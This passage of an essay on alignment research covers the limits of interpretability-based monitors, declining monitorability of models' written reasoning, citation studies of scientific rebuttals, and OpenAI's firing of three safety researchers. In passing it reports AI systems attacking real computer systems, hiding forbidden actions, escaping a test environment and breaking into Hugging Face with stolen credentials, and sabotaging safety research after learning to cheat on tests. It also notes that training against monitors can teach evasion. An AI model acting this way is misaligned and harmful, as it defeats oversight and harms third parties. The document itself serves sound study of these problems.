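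Even a low error rate is a problem at that scale. Suppose one action in 10,000 is dangerous, and a monitor catches 90% of the dangerous actions but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. Among a million actions, it would catch 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms. More than 99% of its alarms would be false, and 10 dangerous actions would still get through. Such a monitor could be very useful for deciding what to examine more closely, but a company could not rely on it alone.

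### Anthropic's reasons, and the weakening of the alternative

Lindsey reported on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but that its interpretability team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The team had found it difficult to fully explain a model's mechanisms, while translating activations was proving workable. It now concentrates on research that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside more basic work on how models think.

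This resembles DeepMind's change a year earlier, but Lindsey's reasons have more to do with need than with disappointment. Claude and other AI systems had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators wanted to know what a model was thinking when it did such things and what had influenced it, and the team had put a lot of effort into answering these questions. These reasons come from the team's own work and from recent models.

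Lindsey's other reason bears on Segerie's preferred alternative. In 2023 Segerie thought there was about a 60% chance that the first human-level AI systems would do their important reasoning in readable text, which people could monitor far more easily than they could decode a network. In his review, he graded that prediction as probably right. By December 2026 it had become less certain. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) also warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could get worse as AI develops.

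The claim that other methods do each job better was therefore mostly right about the tools of 2023 to 2025, but it is becoming less true because the other methods are getting weaker. Interpretability has also improved, though largely by giving up the goal Segerie attacked most strongly, which was to show that a model is safe by listing its features. Neither laboratory now proposes to do this. Nobody rebutted him on that point, and the researchers who might have done so moved on to tasks where a partial understanding of the model is enough.

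A partial view of a model's internals is much more useful for finding a problem than for ruling one out. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Nanda as optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little." Nanda does not expect any current line of research, including interpretability, to provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence, but he thinks the work is still worth doing for the systems that come before it.

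The new monitors also give practical relevance to Yudkowsky's older warning, quoted by Segerie, that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Anthropic wants to catch misbehaviour during training as well as afterwards. A monitor remains useful if developers respond to an alarm by finding and fixing its cause, but if they simply train the model until the alarms stop, they may teach it to think in ways the monitor does not detect.

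## What the field rewards: raising objections, answering them, or neither

When Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed direction in 2025, it thanked several of its critics by name. Researchers have studied the effects of published criticism, mostly in fields far from AI. In several of their studies, other scientists kept citing the criticised papers much as before.

### What a rebuttal does to a paper

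A rebuttal here means any published criticism, whether or not it is right. In 2011 Jeannette Banobi, Trevor Branch and Ray Hilborn of the University of Washington examined seven prominent fisheries papers from *Nature* and *Science* and 24 rebuttals of them, and graded how later authors treated the original papers, from rejection to uncritical acceptance. According to F1000's *Rebut this–nobody will take any notice* (2011), the seven originals had been cited 2,982 times and the 24 rebuttals 323 times in total. The originals averaged 17 times as many citations per year as the rebuttals.

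The Scholarly Kitchen's *Is something fishy going on* (2011) reports that only 5% of citations of the rebutted papers were critical. Authors who cited a rebuttal were generally neutral about the original paper, and authors who didn't cite one accepted the original uncritically. Some cited a rebuttal as if it agreed with the paper it criticised. Citations of the original papers did not fall after the rebuttals appeared. Rebuttals did better in less famous journals, perhaps because they had more room. They averaged 7.2 pages there, compared with 1.7 in *Nature* and *Science*.

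Seven papers from one discipline are a small sample, and the researchers were not neutral. Hilborn had written three rebuttals of a 2006 paper by Boris Worm and others, and Branch one. Their opinions could have influenced how they graded other people's attitudes, but not the citation counts.

Citation counts can miss whether a disputed claim is still being repeated. The Worm paper was still one of the most cited in its field after its authors had almost entirely stopped repeating its projection that all fisheries would collapse by 2048. The paper was mainly about how species loss harms the oceans, but its press release had highlighted the projection. Branch (2013), in *Citation Patterns of a Controversial and High-Impact Paper*, examined 664 papers that cited it and found that only 11% mentioned the projection. Among 55 citing papers that shared an author with the original, only one did.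 Authors in distant fields such as business and religion mentioned it more often, probably because they had not heard about the dispute. Worm and Hilborn had meanwhile met for a radio interview, decided that a public fight helped nobody, and organised a joint study, which found that fishing was at or below sustainable levels in seven of ten well-studied ecosystems.

Results from other disciplines are mixed. *Is Economics Self-Correcting?* (Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer) examined critical comments published in the *American Economic Review* between 2010 and 2020. The comments received few citations. They also made no difference to how often the original papers were cited, even when they identified serious problems. *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (Clark, Connor and Isch, 2023) examined 228 papers whose results other researchers had failed to reproduce. It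 estimated that a failed replication reduced a paper's citations by 14% on average, from about 24 a year to 21, and that the effect grew with time. The study could not rule out other causes, such as a general loss of interest in the subject.

Retraction reduces a paper's citations much more than a rebuttal does. *Self-correction in science* found that it cuts them by more than half. Readers are more likely to see a retraction because it is an official decision attached to the paper itself, while they have to find a rebuttal and judge whether it is right.

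Machine-learning conferences, where much alignment research appears, cannot force authors to retract a paper. The few figures for machine learning resemble those for fisheries. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a critique, published in the respected but smaller journal *Distill*, of a well-known paper on adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool a network). The critique has 2% as many citations as the original. They also discuss the paper on the Doc2Vec method, which has nearly 14,000 citations. One of its two authors has said publicly that the other's results could not be reproduced, but a reader would have to piece this together from comments scattered across the internet.

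### Counting critiques and replies in alignment

Nobody has done a similar citation study for objections to alignment proposals. The closest thing to a list of them is an index of research programmes, published yearly since 2023. The first edition, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety*, said the field had "nearly no ratchet", meaning that researchers had no shared knowledge of what others were doing or of what they had abandoned and why. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* gives each programme's main people, estimated staff size and funders, and usually has a line for critiques.

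Of the first 52 entries with a line for critiques, 31 list at least one, and the compilers found none for the other 21. Sorting the entries by the compilers' staff estimates shows where critics focus.

| Estimated full-time staff | Critique listed | None found |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | 11 | 17 |
| 10 or more | 15 | 4 |
| No estimate | 5 | 0 |

About four in five of the larger programmes have a listed critique, compared with two in five of the smaller ones. It makes sense for critics to focus on the larger programmes, since a mistake in a method that hundreds of people use does more damage. But a new idea may attract money and staff for years before anyone writes down what is wrong with it.

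Replies are much harder to find in the index. Only two of the 52 entries seem to list one. The entry for ARC's heuristic arguments lists a clarification next to a critique. The entry for causal abstraction, a theory of what makes an explanation of a network correct, includes a defence of "subspace interchange" among the programme's publications. This appears to be Wu, Geiger and colleagues' reply to Makelov and colleagues on misleading patching experiments. The compilers report in the same entry that they found no critiques, so at least one of the 21 blanks is wrong.

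The index contains two replies in 52 entries, but it doesn't track replies, so this is a poor estimate of how often critics get an answer. The responses to three of the critiques it lists are known. Several researchers replied directly to Segerie's post on interpretability, and the obfuscated arguments problem led to new debate protocols. The survey of RLHF by Casper and colleagues prompted many papers on particular problems, but no company that uses RLHF is known to have answered it item by item. Two of the three critiques therefore got direct answers, which is probably a higher rate than the average critic can expect, since all three are famous.

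The index is also a flawed list of objections. Its compilers say they are not specialists in most of the subjects and spent about an hour on each entry. Some of the "critiques" are hardly objections to the programme. For example, the one listed for the Center for AI Safety is that various people hated a Californian bill it had supported. In two others, researchers criticise their own work.

*Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* (2025) shows how an error can get into a list of critiques. In 2024 its compilers found no critique of the "neglected approaches" programme at AE Studio, a software consultancy that does alignment research. In 2025 they listed one, titled "The 'Alignment Bonus' is a Dangerous Mirage". A commenter reported that no such post seemed to exist and that its web address looked like a placeholder written by a language model. Anyone who counted the critiques in that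 edition without opening the links would have included this one.

### Longino's four conditions

Even a complete count would show only how often critics get replies, not whether their criticism does any good. In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), the philosopher Helen Longino argued that a scientific community's views deserve trust to the extent that they have survived effective criticism. For criticism to be effective, she argued, a community needs public venues for it, uptake (the community's beliefs change in response over time), shared standards for judging arguments, and equality of intellectual authority, so that nobody wins an argument through power or status. Researchers can meet the uptake condition without giving in to every critic.

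Alignment research has many public venues for criticism, and critics on the forums often get an answer from the person they criticise. Longino also wanted criticism to count for about as much as original research in a scientist's career, but in machine learning it seems to count for less. Schaeffer and colleagues say that conference reviewers are often indifferent to a critique because they never cared about the paper it criticises, and that sometimes a reviewer is connected to that paper and opposes the critique.

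The field acts on objections more than the citation studies might suggest. Debate theorists changed their protocols because of obfuscated arguments, and Google DeepMind stopped treating sparse autoencoders as a route to complete explanations. These changes took years, and both critics and the team's own disappointing results contributed to the second.

The field falls furthest short in agreeing on what would settle a dispute. Christiano and Yudkowsky never agreed on a test that would settle theirs. Sceptics of AI risk have a related complaint. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), they write that they want to engage with people who say this work will destroy the world, but find "no standard argument to respond to, no single text" that the AI safety community agrees on. A commenter on the Effective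 Altruism Forum, where a reader had reposted the essay, objected to their demand for empirical evidence and said Yudkowsky had answered it years before. Neither side accepts the other's idea of what would count as an answer, so each can regard itself as ignored.

Without an agreed standard, a proposal can avoid objections by being vague. Schaeffer and colleagues cite InstaHide, a method meant to keep training data private. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini complained in 2020 that its inventors called it private without defining "private", so nobody could publish a paper claiming to break it. InstaHide nevertheless won second place in the Bell Labs Prize.

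Exact claims make objections easier to settle. The main claim about prover-estimator debate was stated as a theorem, so Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun could show that it was wrong. They offered a repair along with their objection and co-wrote the corrected paper, a more direct reward than most critics in this field get.

Equality of authority is weak in a different way. LessWrong gives more weight to the votes of users whose own posts and comments have earned more votes. This filters out careless criticism, but it also gives established members more say over what others read. A bigger inequality comes from access to AI systems. Højmark and colleagues could examine versions of o3 from different stages of its training only because OpenAI took part in the study. An outsider with the same idea would have had to use open models, and OpenAI could have replied that its own models were different.

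### Votes, annual reviews and prizes

Forum votes reward a post in the days after it appears, when readers know least about whether it is right. LessWrong has tried to correct this since 2019 with an annual review. Users nominate posts at least a year old, review them and vote on which have held up, and the site encourages authors to review their own work. More than a year after his original post, Segerie graded his own claims about interpretability and withdrew some that nobody was still pressing him about. The review is meant to encourage this kind of reassessment.

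The annual review has little effect on the people whose work a post criticises, because they can ignore the review without penalty. Nobody will nominate a weak objection that everyone has forgotten. The review therefore encourages prominent critics to reconsider their objections more than it encourages proposers to answer them.

Prizes have rewarded objections and new proposals, but rarely replies. In 2022 a contest on the Effective Altruism Forum offered $100,000 for criticism of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and whose donors have paid for much of the work on AI safety. Jennifer Lin won one of the top prizes for a review of Ajeya Cotra's forecast of when powerful AI would arrive. The contest offered no prizes for checking whether the criticisms were correct. ARC's ELK prizes instead paid for proposals that could withstand objections.

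### A conference track for refutations

Schaeffer and colleagues want conferences to reward criticism by giving it a track called "Refutations and Critiques". Reviewers would judge whether a submission is correct, addresses a central claim, matters to the field and helps improve the record. They would reject nitpicking and personal attacks. Researchers whose paper is criticised could respond, and the conference would link any accepted critique to the original paper, much as journals do with corrections. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot.

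NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, set a precedent in 2021 when it created a track for datasets and benchmarks because it thought researchers had too little incentive to work on them. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that researchers also have too little incentive to write criticism, and that reviewers cannot catch every error before publication. NeurIPS received more than 27,000 submissions in 2025, about ten times as many as a decade earlier, and reviewers have only a few weeks to examine them. Finding a deep flaw and proving that it matters usually takes much longer.

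The group's evidence is mostly anecdotal, as they acknowledge, and many of the anecdotes come from their own disputes. For example, Schaeffer commented publicly that a paper submitted to the ICLR conference had left out contradictory evidence. By the group's account, the official handling the paper then rejected it, but others at the conference overruled the rejection and selected the paper for special attention. The group warns that each such story probably has two sides.

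Schaeffer and colleagues also discuss objections to their proposal. One is that the main conference tracks already accept important critiques. In 2021, for instance, a group led by Rishabh Agarwal won an award for a paper that re-examined more than 16 well-known papers on reinforcement learning and concluded that many of the claimed improvements were not real. Schaeffer's group replies that the field had by then lost years to an illusion of progress. Another objection is that a special track would encourage hostile or trivial papers. The proposed criteria are meant to prevent this.

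Refutations can also be wrong. One group first reported that a defence against adversarial examples did not work, then found errors in its own experiments and revised the claim. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that critiques need strict review too, possibly with several exchanges between the critics and the original authors.

A track like this would suit disputes about experiments, such as whether sparse autoencoders beat simple probes. It would have helped less with most of the older alignment disputes. The proposals for debate and iterated amplification came out as preprints and ELK as an online report, so there was no conference paper to critique. Arguments about whether AI abilities will jump suddenly would be hard to review under any criteria, because reviewers disagree about what counts as evidence.

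### Who pays for answers

Most of the money goes to using alignment methods rather than to answering objections to them. The 2024 index estimates that more than 1,000 people work on RLHF and related training methods, with funding from most of the industry. It introduces its list of critiques of these methods with "hoo boy". It estimates that ten people or fewer work on ARC's theoretical research, and reports $1.7 million in publicly announced funding for that work over 2023 and 2024. RLHF makes products better, so companies would pay for it even if every objection were true. They have no commercial reason to pay for a theoretical answer to an objection until a product fails in the way the critic predicted.

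Outside the companies, a small number of donors pay for a large share of the work. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the Survival and Flourishing Fund, or both appear in 22 of the 52 entries. Critics and proposers may therefore depend on the same donor, which could discourage harsh criticism. There is no direct evidence that it has, and both funders have supported research programmes that contradict each other. Coefficient Giving also paid for the 2025 index, including its lists of critiques.

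Governments have begun to pay for work on known objections. The UK AI Security Institute launched its Alignment Project in July 2025 with an initial £15 million for outside researchers. The project tries to attract specialists from fields such as complexity theory and game theory by describing open problems in terms they already know. This approach suits objections like obfuscated arguments, which a mathematician can work on without deciding how dangerous AI is. Irving, the institute's chief scientist, co-wrote the original debate proposal and the first version of prover-estimator debate.

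Funders close to a proposal know which objections are serious and are willing to pay for a repair that might take years, but they may be less inclined to pay someone to show that no repair is possible. The work on debate offers some reassurance, since in an October 2026 paper written with one of the inventors of prover-estimator debate, Li and colleagues also proved a limit on what any such protocol can do.

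### The OpenAI dismissals

Many alignment researchers work for the companies whose methods they study, so they can lose their jobs over a dispute about safety. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Chan (2026) reported both sides for the Associated Press in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

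OpenAI said it dismissed the three for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company gave no further details, but said it could not do its work without a high degree of trust.

The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. The dispute followed an incident in July, when a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Korbak said he was told he had been dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody had given him any more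 detail.

Balesni had been working with other companies on OpenAI's commitments to keep its AI systems monitorable. In an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three researchers wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni said he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. In the letter, the researchers wrote that the company's communication about the dismissals had damaged a culture in which staff could disagree openly about safety. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors work inside the company.

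The public evidence isn't enough to tell which account is right. A company can have good reasons to restrict what its staff share about a security incident, and it may be unable to explain a breach without revealing more. It could also use such a rule against people who cause it trouble. Neither account gives a published objection to an alignment method as the reason the three lost their jobs, so the case is only indirect evidence about how the field treats critics.

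It is stronger evidence about the risks of working with outside evaluators. If a researcher's job includes talking to an investigator, but the researcher can lose that job for doing it in the wrong way, other employees have a reason to share less unless the company explains what is allowed. This is true even if OpenAI's account is accurate. Sharing less would most hurt objections that depend on internal evidence, which outsiders cannot collect.

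Other organisations have treated internal critics better. ARC helped Matolcsi to publish his objections to its research plan, though only after he had left. Rohin Shah criticised common ideas about interpretability while working at Google DeepMind, and the company's interpretability team later thanked him for having been right. Both disputes were about research strategy, and neither involved a security incident or confidential information.

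### Are objections too cheap, or critics underpaid?

Some researchers who develop proposals feel that the field over-rewards objections. A critic can gain a reputation for insight with a post written in a weekend, while answering it may take years. Debate is a partial example, since nearly five years passed between the report on obfuscated arguments and the first protocol that partly dealt with them. In ARC's contest, a critic could defeat a proposal by describing one imagined world in which it would fail. Soares covered more than a dozen research programmes in a single post, and some researchers then had to explain that he had misunderstood their work.

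Careful objections take a lot of work. One alignment researcher who had written roughly three long critiques of other people's programmes said that each took something like 100 hours, just to state the disagreement clearly. Barnes and Christiano found the obfuscated arguments problem only after their team had run many debates with human participants. Højmark and colleagues retrained 144 copies of o3 to test whether training had made it seek reward. If careless objections get as much attention as these, the field is rewarding speed rather than criticism in general.

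The opposite view is that critics get too little reward because the people who propose methods also control the jobs, computing power and data. The citation studies support part of this view, since they show that criticism rarely gets as much attention as the work it corrects, even where no company is involved. The researcher who posted a correction only on Twitter, expecting no credit for a paper, is further evidence. The OpenAI dismissals may be a case of people being punished for dissent, depending on whose account is right.

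The record of alignment research also partly contradicts this view. Many of the most damaging objections came from people inside the companies, or from outsiders the companies had helped. Irving and colleagues published doubts about debate when they proposed it. OpenAI employees measured how far RLHF can be pushed before its results get worse, and Anthropic employees showed that a model that learns to cheat on programming tests may start to sabotage safety research. The companies' control over models and data didn't prevent this criticism, but it gave them a large say in which objections anyone could test. Outsiders seldom learn about tests that a company decides not to run or publish.

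Whether the field rewards an objection depends on the kind of objection. Arguing on a forum that a whole plan will fail takes little work and can make the writer well known, even if no one ever shows the argument to be right. Correcting a published result or testing a company's own model takes far more work, often requires permission, and brings less credit than developing a new method.

Answers also earn the most credit when they produce something new. Researchers who responded to obfuscated arguments with a new protocol, or to unreadable neurons with a new tool, got publications and funding for it. Reporting that the answer to an old question is still unclear earns much less. When Wei Dai asked whether Ought's inconclusive experiment on splitting up arguments had been its last, a short reply would have told other researchers whether to continue the work, but no one had much to gain by writing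 it.
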